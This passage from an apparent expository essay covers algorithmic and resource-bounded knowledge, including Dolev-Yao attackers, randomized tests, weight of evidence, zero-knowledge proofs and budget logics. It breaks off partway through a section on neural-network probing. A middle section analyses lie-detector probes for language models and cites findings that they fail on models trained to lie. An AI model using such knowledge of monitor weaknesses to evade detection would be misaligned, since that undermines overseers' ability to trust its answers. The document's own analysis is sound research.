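Password guessing is a more realistic example of the gap. Suppose a server sends a user a random number, and the user returns it encrypted with their password. An eavesdropper who records both messages can guess a password, encrypt the random number with it, and compare the result with what the user sent. The Dolev-Yao algorithm misses this attack because the eavesdropper can't extract the password from either message. Halpern and Pucella write a stronger algorithm, based on work by Gavin Lowe, that also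 outputs "Yes" when the eavesdropper could confirm a guess from the intercepted messages.

The question "do I have this password?" already contains the password, so the algorithm only has to check it. A "Yes" therefore shows only that the attacker would recognise the right password after trying it. The attacker may still be unable to find it in a reasonable time. A computer can find a short password by trying all the possibilities, but this would take far too long for a long random one.

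Even a well-chosen algorithm represents only one attacker. A proof that an agent lacks algorithmic knowledge therefore applies only to the algorithm in the model, while a proof that it lacks implicit knowledge holds whatever algorithm the agent uses.

Cryptographers usually want security against every efficient algorithm, including those that make random choices. To represent this, Halpern and Pucella return to the 1994 version, which puts the algorithm in the attacker's local state. The system then contains the runs of the protocol against each efficient algorithm. But one efficient algorithm happens to have the right key written into it, so an analyst cannot require every algorithm to fail every time. The analyst must instead require that success be very unlikely, which *X* alone cannot express.

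### Does algorithmic knowledge have laws of its own?

Logicians usually study knowledge through the laws it obeys, but *X* obeys no interesting laws if the modeller may choose any algorithm. This might suggest that *X* is just a list of sentences.

The objection is right about unrestricted algorithms. But an analyst normally has a particular agent in mind, and its algorithm may have plenty of structure. Pucella studies algorithms that start from an agent's observations and search for a derivation using a fixed set of rules. Each rule then gives a law of *X*. The Dolev-Yao rules, for instance, give these:

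- If the attacker algorithmically knows that it has two messages joined together, it algorithmically knows that it has each of them.
- If the attacker algorithmically knows that it has an encrypted message and the key that opens it, it algorithmically knows that it has the contents.

All agents of this kind also share some laws. For example, they never lose algorithmic knowledge by observing more, because a derivation still works when more facts are added. A program that stops searching when it has too much data could lose knowledge this way.

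The rules can include some ordinary logic without making the agent omniscient. Pucella describes a set of rules that lets an agent infer *ψ* from *φ* and "*φ* implies *ψ*", so the agent's algorithmic knowledge is closed under known implication. But the rules are incomplete. An agent with only these rules cannot reason by cases, so it might know both "if the door is open, the alarm is on" and "if the door is not open, the alarm is on" and still be unable to conclude that the alarm is on.

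A program can apply these rules in time proportional to the length of its input. Even with all the rules of binary multiplication written out, it could not derive the factors of a 617-digit number this way unless factoring turned out to be easy. Closure under implication gave the machine those factors in awareness logic, but it does not do so here, because the machine must also derive the implications.

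Pucella proved that the laws obtained from a set of rules, together with the laws of *K* and a few general principles about observations, are complete for agents that have at least those rules, but not for agents that have exactly those rules. We can use the laws to prove that an agent can derive something, but not that it can't, since an agent with extra rules might be able to.

This matters for security, where the main question is usually what an attacker cannot extract. To answer it, an analyst has to run the algorithm on the messages in question and check whether it does not return "Yes". This is practical for the Dolev-Yao rules because whenever a derivation exists, one exists that uses only pieces of the intercepted messages, the target and the rules themselves. A program can search for such a derivation in polynomial time.

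## What does a yes from an unreliable algorithm show?

A sound knowledge algorithm never gives a wrong definite answer, but many useful programs sometimes do, because they make random choices or rely on noisy sensors. In 2005 Halpern and Pucella extended algorithmic knowledge to such programs and asked what an agent learns when one of them answers "Yes".

### Coin tosses as an input

If a knowledge algorithm tosses coins, it may answer "Yes" to *φ* on one run and "No" on the next with the same data, so *Xφ* has no definite truth value. A modeller could give sentences probabilities instead of truth values, but it is unclear how to treat compound sentences. Multiplying the probabilities of *φ* and *ψ* gives the probability of "*φ* and *ψ*" only if the two are independent, and a sentence and its negation are independent only when one of them is certain.

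Halpern and Pucella instead give the algorithm the results of the coin tosses as an extra input. Once the sequence of heads and tails is fixed, the program is deterministic:

*Xφ* is true at a state with toss sequence *v* exactly when *A*(*φ*, *d*, *v*) = "Yes", where *d* is the agent's local data.

The modeller also specifies how likely each sequence is. The probability that the algorithm answers "Yes" at a state is the total probability of the sequences that lead to "Yes" there.

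The agent does not know how the coins will land, so *Kφ* now requires *φ* to be true at every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, for every sequence of tosses. An agent can therefore algorithmically know *φ* without implicitly knowing that it algorithmically knows *φ*. The same is true of algorithms that read a sensor.

### Guessing a key

Halpern and Pucella first apply this to an eavesdropper who has the abilities of a Dolev-Yao attacker and also tries *r* randomly chosen keys. They assume that anyone who decrypts a message correctly can recognise the result, so a "Yes" is still always right, and chance affects only whether the eavesdropper succeeds.

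Let *u* be the number of different keys used in the intercepted messages and *N* the number of possible keys, with *u* less than half of *N*. If the attacker is not certain to extract a message, the probability of extracting it is less than

1 − e^(−2*ru*/*N*).

In the proof, a guess is useless if it matches none of the *u* keys. One guess misses them all with probability 1 − *u*/*N*, so *r* guesses all miss with probability (1 − *u*/*N*)^*r*. This is greater than e^(−2*ru*/*N*) when *u*/*N* is below one half.

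Suppose the keys are 40 bits long, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible keys, and the intercepted messages use 10 of them. An attacker who makes a million random guesses then has less than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of success. For 128-bit keys, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻³². An analyst can therefore state that an attacker who guesses at random is very unlikely to learn a secret, but a cleverer attack needs its own analysis.

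### Testing whether a number is prime

Other randomised algorithms, such as the primality test that Michael Rabin published in 1980, can answer "Yes" wrongly. To test a number *n*, the program picks a random number *a* between 1 and *n* − 1 and does a quick calculation with the two. Every *a* passes if *n* is prime, but at least half fail if *n* is composite (a product of smaller numbers). The program answers "Yes, *n* is prime" if *a* passes and "No" if it fails, so a "No" is always right.

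The number 91 is 7 × 13, so it is not prime. To test it, the program raises *a* to the 45th power and finds the remainder after division by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would always be 1 or 90. The program correctly answers "No" for *a* = 2, where the remainder is 57, but wrongly answers "Yes" for *a* = 10, where it is 90. It gives this wrong answer for 18 of the 90 possible values of *a*, so one round is wrong with probability 1/5.

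The program can repeat the test with a new random *a* each time and answer "Yes" only if every round is passed:

| Rounds | Highest possible chance of a wrong "Yes" | Chance of a wrong "Yes" for 91 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 95 trillion |

The middle column applies to every composite number, even one that an opponent has chosen to fool the test, because the program picks *a* after the number is chosen.

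A machine can also avoid the error entirely. Gary Miller's earlier version, from 1976, makes no random choices, but its correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the conjecture in November 2026 with the help of the company's model Claude. Miller's method may have to try about four million values of *a* for a 617-digit number, while 20 random ones already make an error extremely unlikely.

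### Weight of evidence

Rabin's result says how likely a "Yes" is if the number is composite. Someone who has just received a "Yes" wants to know how likely the number is to be prime, which also depends on how likely it was beforehand. This earlier probability is called the prior, and often nobody knows it. Halpern and Pucella therefore use a measure of evidence that does not require one:

weight of "Yes" for *φ* = *p* / (*p* + *q*),

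where *p* is the probability of "Yes" if *φ* is true, and *q* is the probability of "Yes" if *φ* is false. A weight of 1 means that the answer establishes *φ*, 0 means that it rules *φ* out, and 1/2 means that it favours neither side.

Suppose Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed. His algorithm tosses it once and answers "Yes, it is double-headed" if it lands heads. The algorithm always answers "Yes" for a double-headed coin and does so half the time for a fair one, so a "Yes" gives "double-headed" a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. After a "No", the weight for "double-headed" is 0, because a double-headed coin cannot land tails.

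For several independent observations, Halpern and Pucella, in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, multiply the weights for each hypothesis and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. After *k* heads in a row, the weight for "double-headed" is

(2/3)^*k* / ((2/3)^*k* + (1/3)^*k*) = 1/(1 + 2^(−*k*)).

This looks like a probability, but it equals the probability that the coin is double-headed only if Bob started out thinking the two kinds equally likely. Suppose instead that he drew the coin from a bag of 1,000, of which exactly one is double-headed. By Bayes' rule, the probability after *k* heads is

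0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 2^(−*k*)).

| Heads in a row | Weight for "double-headed" | Probability that it is double-headed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 99.9% |

After ten heads the weight is almost 1, but the probability that Bob drew the double-headed coin is only about one half. If someone tossed every coin in the bag ten times, the double-headed coin would land heads every time, and on average so would about one of the 999 fair coins. No fixed number of heads is enough for every prior. If the bag held a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, 20 heads would leave about a 0.1% chance that Bob had drawn the double-headed one.

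### Evidence about a stored number

Logical omniscience is a problem again if the number being tested is in the agent's own memory. In the standard model, a machine that stores a prime already knows that the number is prime, so the weight for "prime" is 1 before any test and the test adds nothing.

Halpern and Pucella solve this with impossible worlds, as in the example of Alice. The agent considers one world where the number is prime and many where it is composite, each with a different number of failing values of *a*. The probability of a wrong "Yes" varies between these worlds but is never more than 1/2. The weight therefore varies too, so Halpern and Pucella use its lowest and highest values. After one round of Rabin's test, a "Yes" has a weight of at least 2/3 for "prime", as the test's designer would expect.

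### Reliable algorithms

Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (*α*, *β*)-reliable for *φ* if it meets two conditions:

- at every state where *φ* is true, it answers "Yes" with probability at least *α*;
- at every state where *φ* is false, it answers "Yes" with probability at most *β*.

One round of Rabin's test is (1, 1/2)-reliable for "*n* is prime", and 20 rounds are (1, 2⁻²⁰)-reliable.

Suppose *α* and *β* are not both 0, the algorithm always answers "Yes" or "No" to *φ*, and the agent does not implicitly know that *φ* is false. By their theorem, a "Yes" then has a weight of at least *α*/(*α* + *β*) as evidence for *φ*. This is because *p*/(*p* + *q*) rises with *p* and falls with *q*, so it is smallest when *p* is as low and *q* as high as the definition allows.

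Similarly, the weight for *φ* after a "No" is at most (1 − *α*)/(2 − *α* − *β*) if *α* and *β* are not both 1 and the agent does not implicitly know *φ*. For a (3/4, 1/4)-reliable algorithm, the weight for *φ* is thus at least 3/4 after a "Yes" and at most 1/4 after a "No".

An agent with no definite prior can still use these results by asking how high the prior would have to be. Halpern and Pucella give the example of a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm. If the prior is at least 1 in 100, a "Yes" makes the fact at least 90% probable, which may be enough to act on. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, the guarantee is only 50%. Out of a million cases, the fact is then true in 1,000 and false in 999,000, and the algorithm may say "Yes" in as few as 999 of the true cases and in 999 of the false ones.

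### What a detector's answer is worth

The same reasoning applies to any detector of what a machine knows or believes. Its "Yes" is evidence, and to weigh it an engineer needs to know both how often the detector answers "Yes" when the claim being tested is true and how often it does so when the claim is false.

Lie detectors for people show why overall accuracy is not enough. An example in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concerns 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes a more accurate test than the evidence on polygraphs supports, and compares two thresholds for failing it:

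| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Weight of a failed test for "spy" | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.83 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 0.98 | 5% |

The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing it is therefore very weak evidence that an employee is not a spy, although failing it is stronger evidence of spying than failing the sensitive test.

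The prior matters just as much. The National Research Council also describes a test for which, when half of the people examined are deceptive, 81% of those it identifies as deceptive actually are. If only 1 in 1,000 are deceptive, that figure falls to 0.4%, although the weight of a failed test is 0.81 in both settings.

Some lie detectors for language models are probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, re-examined a probe that had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. After they corrected a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, it caught 73.2%. By Halpern and Pucella's formula, the weight that a "Yes" gives to "the model lied" hardly changes, falling from 0.990 to 0.987. But the weight that a "No" gives to "the model lied" rises from 0.04 to 0.21,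 so a "No" is much weaker evidence that the model was honest.

Cooney and colleagues report many of their results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Balanced accuracy does not determine the weight of a "Yes". A detector that catches 31% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 65%, and its "Yes" has weight 0.97. One that catches 65% of lies and flags 35% of honest answers has the same balanced accuracy, but its "Yes" has weight 0.65.

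Measured rates also give a weaker guarantee than Halpern and Pucella's definition, which sets a limit for every state. Rabin's test meets that limit because the program makes a new random choice for each number. A typical probe makes no random choices, so in each state it answers "Yes" with probability 0 or 1. If it flags even one honest answer among the states in the model, *β* must be 1, and the weight guaranteed by the theorem is then at most 1/2. Running the probe 20 times on the same activity does not help, because it gives the same answer every time.

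An engineer who relies on measured rates must therefore assume that new cases resemble the test cases. Cooney and colleagues found that this assumption can fail badly. They tested three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to its answers. The detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts instructed or pressured models to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 flags honest answers as often as lies, so its "Yes" has weight 1/2 and provides no evidence.

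To measure the two rates, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest answers. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples for strategic deception. A model that deceives someone in a fictional scenario may only be following an instruction to play a role, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may change what it believes instead. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing what a model believes is a form of lie detection, so researchers can test a detector only on lies that some other method can already expose.

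## How can limits of time and memory be written into the definition of knowledge?

The definition of algorithmic knowledge doesn't limit computation, so the modeller has to pick an algorithm that is fast enough. Other definitions include a limit, either on the time an algorithm may take, the number of reasoning steps, the length of a proof, or the resources used to gather evidence. Each leaves something else unlimited, which can make the agent logically omniscient again.

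### Efficient algorithms for recognising knowledge

Moses and Tuttle's work on the firing squad showed that processors can have knowledge that no practical program always recognises, unless P = NP. Yoram Moses then proposed a definition of resource-bounded knowledge, which he published in 1988. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, summarise it from his manuscript as implicit knowledge with one extra requirement:

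An agent has resource-bounded knowledge of *φ* at a point exactly when *Kφ* is true there and some efficient algorithm can decide, from the agent's local state alone, whether *Kφ* is true.

The algorithm must run in polynomial time and give the right answer at every point of the system. This suits programs that act on what they know, because a processor that must act as soon as it knows a certain fact needs a definite answer in every round.

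Fischer and Zuck found the definition too strict for cryptography. Suppose a machine stores a 617-digit product of two secret primes, and at a few points of the system it also has one of the primes in memory. At those points it can easily compute the hundredth binary digit of the smaller prime. At all other points it has only the product, and nobody has published an efficient algorithm for finding the digit from the product alone. Unless such an algorithm exists, the machine does not have resource-bounded knowledge of the digit at any point, even where it has the prime in memory. Fischer and Zuck call what the machine has at the points where it can compute the digit "accidental knowledge".

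Their own notion, relative knowledge, allows for it. They fix an efficient program *M* that takes the agent's local state and returns either a correct value or "?". The agent knows the value relative to *M* at the points where *M* returns it. For the machine above, *M* could check whether memory contains a number that divides the product, compute the digit if it does, and return "?" if it doesn't. An agent that knows a fact relative to *M* also knows it implicitly, because *M* gives the same correct answer at every point with the same local state.

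### What interactive proofs require

Fischer and Zuck wanted to describe interactive proofs, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it of a claim. The verifier can toss coins but has limited computing power. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

*K* cannot express what the verifier learns from an interactive proof if the claim is about numbers it already has, because the verifier implicitly knows the claim before the exchange begins. An interactive proof also leaves a small chance of error, so a suitable definition of knowledge has to allow for probability.

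Halpern, Moses and Mark Tuttle introduced practical knowledge in 1988 to build these limits into the definition. Roughly, a verifier practically knows a claim if an efficient randomised test on its own data returns "Yes", and the test would very rarely do so if the claim were false. They used this notion to define interactive proofs, and showed that a zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier no practical knowledge of any fact other than the one being proved. They did not find a formula about knowledge that holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge, but *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (2009) supplied one.

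Cryptographers usually say a verifier has learned nothing if it could have produced the same messages by itself in polynomial time. That time may be much longer than the verifier spent, so the exchange may still have saved it a lot of work. Pass (2006) therefore proposed a stricter standard in *A precise computational approach to knowledge*, which compares what a player gains with the computation it did.

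### Getting a secret out of a machine

Some interactive proofs show that the prover has something. For example, a user might log in by proving that they have a secret key without revealing it. Everyone agrees that the key exists, so there is no disputed mathematical claim to prove. Feige, Fiat and Shamir designed an identification scheme of this kind in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*. They called the notion of knowledge "very fuzzy" and admitted that it was unclear at first what such a proof proves.

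Under cryptographers' definition, a machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, can obtain the secret by running the machine. The extractor may choose the messages the machine receives and may return the machine to an earlier state to try a different message.

A standard example uses square roots modulo *n*, so after every multiplication we keep only the remainder on division by *n*. Let *n* = 7 × 11 = 77. The public number is *y* = 23, and the prover's secret is *s* = 10, a square root of 23 because 10² = 100 leaves remainder 23. The other square roots of 23 are 32, 45 and 67.

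In practice *n* has hundreds of digits and its factors are secret. Finding square roots is then as hard as factoring *n*, a result of Rabin's that the computer scientist Bennet Yee cites in *bsy's Explanation of Zero Knowledge Proofs*. The small example shows half of the reason, since someone who has both 10 and 45 can subtract them to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77.

Each round of the protocol has four steps:

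1. The prover picks a random number *r*, say 6, and sends its square, 36. This is the prover's commitment.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1, as a challenge.
3. If the challenge is 0, the prover answers with *r*, which is 6. If it is 1, the prover answers with *r* × *s*, which is 60.
4. The verifier squares the answer. After a 0, the result should equal the commitment, and 6² is indeed 36. After a 1, it should equal the commitment times *y*. Here 60² = 3,600 and 36 × 23 = 828 both leave remainder 58.

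Neither answer reveals the secret by itself. The number 6 is the random number *r*, and 60 is the secret multiplied by *r*, which a verifier that receives 60 doesn't know. But the two answers together give 60 / 6 = 10. The verifier never receives both, because the prover picks a new *r* for every round. An extractor can get both by running the prover until it has sent 36, then sending a 0 and recording the answer. It then returns the prover to its state just after sending 36, and sends a 1.

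An impostor who does not know a square root of 23 can prepare for only one of the two challenges. To prepare for a 0, the impostor follows the protocol. To prepare for a 1, they choose the answer first, say 5, and work out a commitment to match it. The number 58 works, since 58 × 23 = 1,334 leaves a remainder of 25, which is 5². But if the challenge is 0, they need a square root of 58. The impostor therefore passes each round with probability 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million.

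The same trick shows why the protocol reveals nothing about the secret. Anyone can produce a record that looks just like a real one by choosing the challenge and the answer first, then calculating a matching commitment.

### What the verifier can conclude

A dishonest prover need not follow either of the impostor's strategies, so Fischer and Zuck proved a result about every efficient prover. Suppose there are 20 rounds, and fix the results of the prover's own coin tosses. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of challenges:

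- If the prover would pass on two of these sequences, consider the first round in which they differ. Everything before that round is the same in both, so the prover has made the same commitment and can answer both challenges. An extractor that starts from either sequence and changes one challenge at a time will find this round and calculate a square root.
- If the prover would pass on only one sequence, the extractor fails. But the verifier picks that sequence with a probability of only 1 in 1,048,576.

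The share of runs in which the extractor obtains a square root is therefore at least the share in which the verifier accepts, minus about one in a million. Fischer and Zuck show that after 20 rounds, the verifier can believe with confidence of at least 1,023/1,024 that the prover can compute a square root with a probability of at least 1,023/1,024.

This confidence, like the weight of evidence, is not the probability that a prover who has passed knows a square root. If only impostors tried to log in, acceptances would be very rare, but every one would be a mistake.

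Algorithmic knowledge requires the agent to compute the answer itself, whereas in extraction a separate algorithm computes it from the agent's outputs. The honest prover in the example never outputs its secret, 10, and may have no routine for doing so. Its own knowledge algorithm might answer "?" to a question about the secret, yet the extractor can compute the secret from two of the prover's ordinary answers.

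Whether a prover counts as knowing something therefore depends on what the extractor can compute by itself. If someone discovered a fast way to factor, an extractor could ignore the prover and calculate a square root from *n* and *y*, so every prover would count as knowing a square root.

Square roots also show why Fischer and Zuck define knowledge of values as well as of sentences. An agent can know a digit of some root in each position without knowing a root. For example, it could know that some root of 23 starts with 1 and that some root ends with 2, but combining these digits gives 12, which is not a root.

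### Counting steps of reasoning

In *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (2015), Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque argue that a formal account of common sense has to specify what reasoning the agent is expected to do, because drawing every logical consequence is physically impossible. Konolige specified the agent's inference rules, but his agent believes everything that can be derived with those rules, however long the derivation. Step logics also record when the agent derives each belief.

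Suppose the vaccine store's computer starts with three sentences: the room was above freezing; if the room was above freezing, the vaccine is useless; and if the vaccine is useless, the morning clinic must be cancelled. After one step it has concluded that the vaccine is useless, and after two that the clinic must be cancelled. If the clinic opens after one step, the computer reaches the second conclusion too late.

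A single step can still require a lot of computation. Suppose that in each step an agent joins every pair of its sentences with "and", in both orders, and also joins each sentence with itself. An agent that starts with 3 sentences has 12 after one step, 147 after two and 21,612 after three. A model that limits only the number of steps may therefore describe an agent that no computer could imitate for long.

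*Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (Ho, 2001) represents reasoning explicitly in its formulas. One operator means "after some reasoning, the agent will know". An agent that knows *φ* and "*φ* implies *ψ*" may not know *ψ* yet, but it will after some reasoning if it chooses to draw the conclusion. Such an agent is rational without being omniscient. But "some reasoning" could take longer than the age of the universe, so the operator does not distinguish between coming to know an easy sum and coming to know the factors of a 617-digit number.

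For decisions with a deadline, Ho therefore considers what an agent can infer within a given amount of time. The machine that divides 8051 by each prime in turn, for example, needs 23 divisions to find a factor. With a limit of *n* steps, knowledge is no longer closed under known implication, because an agent may need all *n* steps to reach the premises and have none left for the conclusion.

Limits on memory work differently from limits on time. An agent that can read from a long list of facts but hold only two sentences in working memory can still follow the vaccine argument. It reads the first two sentences, replaces one of them with their conclusion, replaces the other with the third sentence, and concludes that the clinic must be cancelled. If it could hold only one sentence, it could never combine two premises, however much time it had.

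A limit on memory does little to prevent factoring, because trial division needs room only for the number, the current divisor and some intermediate results. A machine with a few kilobytes of memory and unlimited time would eventually factor a 617-digit number, so a realistic definition also has to limit time.

### Length of proofs

We could also measure effort by the length of the shortest proof, but a short proof can be very hard to find. Jago's ranking of impossible worlds by proof size has the same weakness.

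Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets used proof length to test whole logics for omniscience. Under their test, a logic avoids omniscience if, whenever "the agent knows *F*" is valid in it, *F* has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that knowledge statement.

The standard logic of *K* probably fails the test. If *F* is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever the truth values of its basic propositions, then *KF* is valid and only one symbol longer than *F*. To pass, the logic would therefore need a short proof of every tautology. This would imply that NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

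Justification logics avoid logical omniscience by replacing "the agent knows *F*" with "*t* is the agent's evidence for *F*", where the expression *t* records how the agent could prove *F*. If every proof of *F* is long, the knowledge statement is long too.

Artemov and Kuznets also proposed a stronger test, which requires an algorithm that can find the proof in polynomial time. This test fits the factoring problem better because it covers the search for a proof as well as the proof itself. Both tests apply to a logic, and neither determines how much a particular machine can work out.

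### The analyst's own limits

An analyst who uses one of these logics has limited resources too. A typical task is to check whether a specification is satisfiable, meaning that it is true at some state of some model. Pucella calculated how hard this is when agents reason with a set of deduction rules:

| Agents | Rules | Difficulty of checking satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| One | any | NP-complete |
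| Two or more | any | PSPACE-complete |
| One | a particular set | NP-hard, and as hard as the rules make it |

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The first two results also hold for the standard logic of *K*, so adding explicit knowledge to the language does not make the analyst's task harder in this sense.

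With a particular set of rules, the difficulty of the problem depends on how hard it is to decide what follows from those rules. For one agent, the problem stays NP-complete if deciding what follows is in NP and the model limits the number of observations at each state.

None of these results measures the agent's own effort. A Dolev-Yao attacker needs only polynomial time, even if an analyst needs much longer to check a specification that mentions the attacker. Fischer and Zuck likewise don't think their logic needs an efficient decision procedure, since they use it to describe agents with limited resources, and those agents don't have to use it themselves.

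One agent may still have to reason about another's abilities. Pucella shows how to give Alice a copy of Eve's rules, rewritten as rules about what Eve explicitly knows. If Alice also knows which messages Eve has intercepted, she can work out which secrets Eve can extract.

A less obvious gap in his logic is that it treats "*φ* or *ψ*" as shorthand for "*φ* and *ψ* are not both false". The agent therefore explicitly knows the first statement whenever it explicitly knows the second, and vice versa, even if no rule connects them. To avoid this, the modeller has to make "or" a separate symbol with its own rules.

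### Paying for evidence

Agents also need resources to obtain information. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) develops a family of logics for this. The logics represent a piece of evidence by the set of states it leaves open, and attach to it the budgets that are enough to obtain it, which may differ from state to state.

A budget can be an amount of time or battery charge, or a set of access rights to a database. The logics need only a rule for combining two resources and a rule for choosing between them, which form a semiring. The combining rule can be addition, as when a robot uses 3 units of charge on one measurement and 4 on another, for a total of 7. It can also be the maximum, as when an observer waits for two signals that arrive after 3 and 4 seconds, for a total wait of 4 seconds.

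The main operators are:

- *F* with budget *a*: the agent can obtain evidence for *φ* within *a*, though the evidence may be misleading.
- □ with budget *a*: the agent can obtain truthful evidence for *φ* within *a*.
- *B* with budgets *a* and *b*: the agent can obtain evidence for *φ* within *a*, and no consistent evidence that is obtainable within *b* contradicts it.
- *K* with budgets *a* and *b*: the same as *B*, but the evidence for *φ* is also truthful.

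Suppose the cold store is above freezing. A sensor reading uses 1 unit of resources and correctly shows this. A search through the paper log uses 5 units and turns up an entry that wrongly says the room is below freezing. With a budget of 1 for evidence and 1 for objections, the agent knows that the room is above freezing. If the budget for objections rises to 5, the agent no longer knows this, because the log contradicts the sensor. Raising the evidence budget can only add knowledge, and raising the objections budget can only remove it. Majer and colleagues suggest that two small budgets could describe people who accept a claim in a hurry, as on social networks.

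They prove that their axioms are sound and strongly complete for several classes of models, which means that a conclusion follows from a set of assumptions in every model of the class exactly when it can be derived from those assumptions using the axioms. They also prove limits on what formulas can express. For example, no formula in the basic language picks out exactly the models in which evidence has the same price at every state. Adding an operator for "true at every state" makes this possible for the main kind of model they study. They leave open whether any algorithm can always decide if a formula is valid and, if so, how hard the problem is.

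In these logics, gathering evidence uses up a budget but reasoning does not. Under one of their rules, if "*φ* implies *ψ*" is provable, any budget that is enough for evidence of *φ* is also enough for evidence of *ψ*. The models treat necessary truths in the same way. If a machine can read its stored number without using any of its budget, the evidence leaves open only states with that number. The number has the same prime factors in all of those states, so the machine also gets the factors without using any of its budget.

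Majer and colleagues allow even a tautology to have a cost, and mention hard mathematical proofs as a reason. But the same rule gives all provable sentences an equal cost, so "it is raining or it is not raining" has the same cost as the hardest theorem.

Whether knowledge is closed under known implication depends on how resources combine. Suppose obtaining evidence for *p* takes 3 units of charge and obtaining evidence for "*p* implies *q*" takes 4. A robot with 5 units can obtain either piece of evidence, but may be unable to establish *q*, which requires both. If the evidence instead takes 3 and 4 seconds to arrive, an observer who waits 4 seconds gets both pieces and therefore *q*. With waiting times, an observer that has time to learn *p* and "*p* implies *q*" separately also has time to learn *q*.

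### How omniscience returns

The definitions leave different things unlimited:

| Definition | What it limits | What it leaves unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-bounded knowledge | time to decide whether *Kφ* is true | length of the program |
| Relative knowledge | time to return a value or "?" | choice of program |
| Extraction | time to obtain the secret | how much of the work the extractor does |
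| Step logics | number of steps | work within each step |
| Test by proof length | length of the shortest proof | time to find it |
| Knowledge on a budget | cost of evidence | cost of drawing conclusions |

The freedom to choose a program causes the most trouble. Suppose we drop the reference to a particular *M* and say that an agent feasibly knows *φ* if it knows *φ* relative to some efficient program. This turns out to be the same as implicit knowledge:

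1. Suppose *Kφ* is true at a point where the agent's local state is *s*. Consider the program that compares its input with *s*, and answers "*φ* is true" if they match and "?" if they don't.
2. The program is fast, since it only compares two strings.
3. It is never wrong, because *φ* is true at every point where the agent's local state is *s*.

So the agent knows *φ* relative to this program, and all the laws of omniscience hold again. For RSA-896, the program would contain the number and one of its prime factors. Such a program existed mathematically long before anyone factored the number, but nobody could have written it down.

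When the question is about a single input, requiring that "some efficient algorithm exists" rules nothing out, because some trivial program always gives the right answer for that input. The two trivial programs for the halting problem were an example. This argument does not refute Fischer and Zuck, because they always name the program.

Theoretical computer scientists usually avoid the problem by considering infinitely many inputs at once. They define an efficient extractor as a single method that works for every *n* and *y* and uses the prover as a source of information. Requiring only that each pair of numbers have its own extractor would not work, because one that prints a square root would always meet that requirement.

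However, a claim about infinitely many inputs implies little about inputs of one size. A polynomial-time algorithm may take *k*¹⁰⁰ steps on inputs of *k* bits. For a 2048-bit number, this allows about 10³³¹ steps, more than enough for trial division.

In a finite system, a polynomial limit on running time excludes nothing, because a program could contain a table of all the answers. For example, a factoring program could contain a table of all 2048-bit numbers and their factors. The table would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, but the limit does not restrict the length of the program.

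A modeller can instead set an exact limit on running time, such as a trillion instructions, and also limit the length of the program. The length limit rules out the giant table, but not a program that stores a factor of one particular number, because a prime factor of RSA-896 fits into about 56 bytes.

Under an exact time limit, what a system knows also depends on its hardware. Suppose a system counts as knowing whatever it can compute within a month. A cluster of 1,000 graphics processors would then know the factors of RSA-896, since it could have done the 30 GPU-years of work in about 11 days, but a single processor with the same number in memory would not. A polynomial-time limit is less sensitive to hardware, because ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown.

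A claim about what a particular machine knows is most useful when it includes both the time or memory limit and the program. An engineer who says that a server can factor its stored number within an hour should be able to produce the program that does it. If the program already contains the factors, anyone who reads it can see that the knowledge came from the programmer.

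## How do experiments tell what a neural network can use from what it merely contains?

Researchers often use probes to study what a neural network knows. In a typical experiment, a language model processes many sentences, and the researcher records the numbers that one layer produces for each word. The researcher then trains a probe to predict from those numbers whether the word is, say, a noun or a verb. If the probe does well on new sentences, the researcher may conclude that the network "knows" about nouns and verbs. But if "knows" means only that the information is somewhere in the activity, the problem of logical omniscience returns, because the network would then know everything its activity determines, including what it can't compute.

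### Why the information is always there

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treated probing as an attempt to measure mutual information. The entropy *H*(*T*) of a property *T* is the uncertainty about it in bits, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Mutual information is the amount by which observing the activity *R* reduces this uncertainty:

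*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*).

Their example is BERT, a language model that represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the whole sentence. The argument has three steps:

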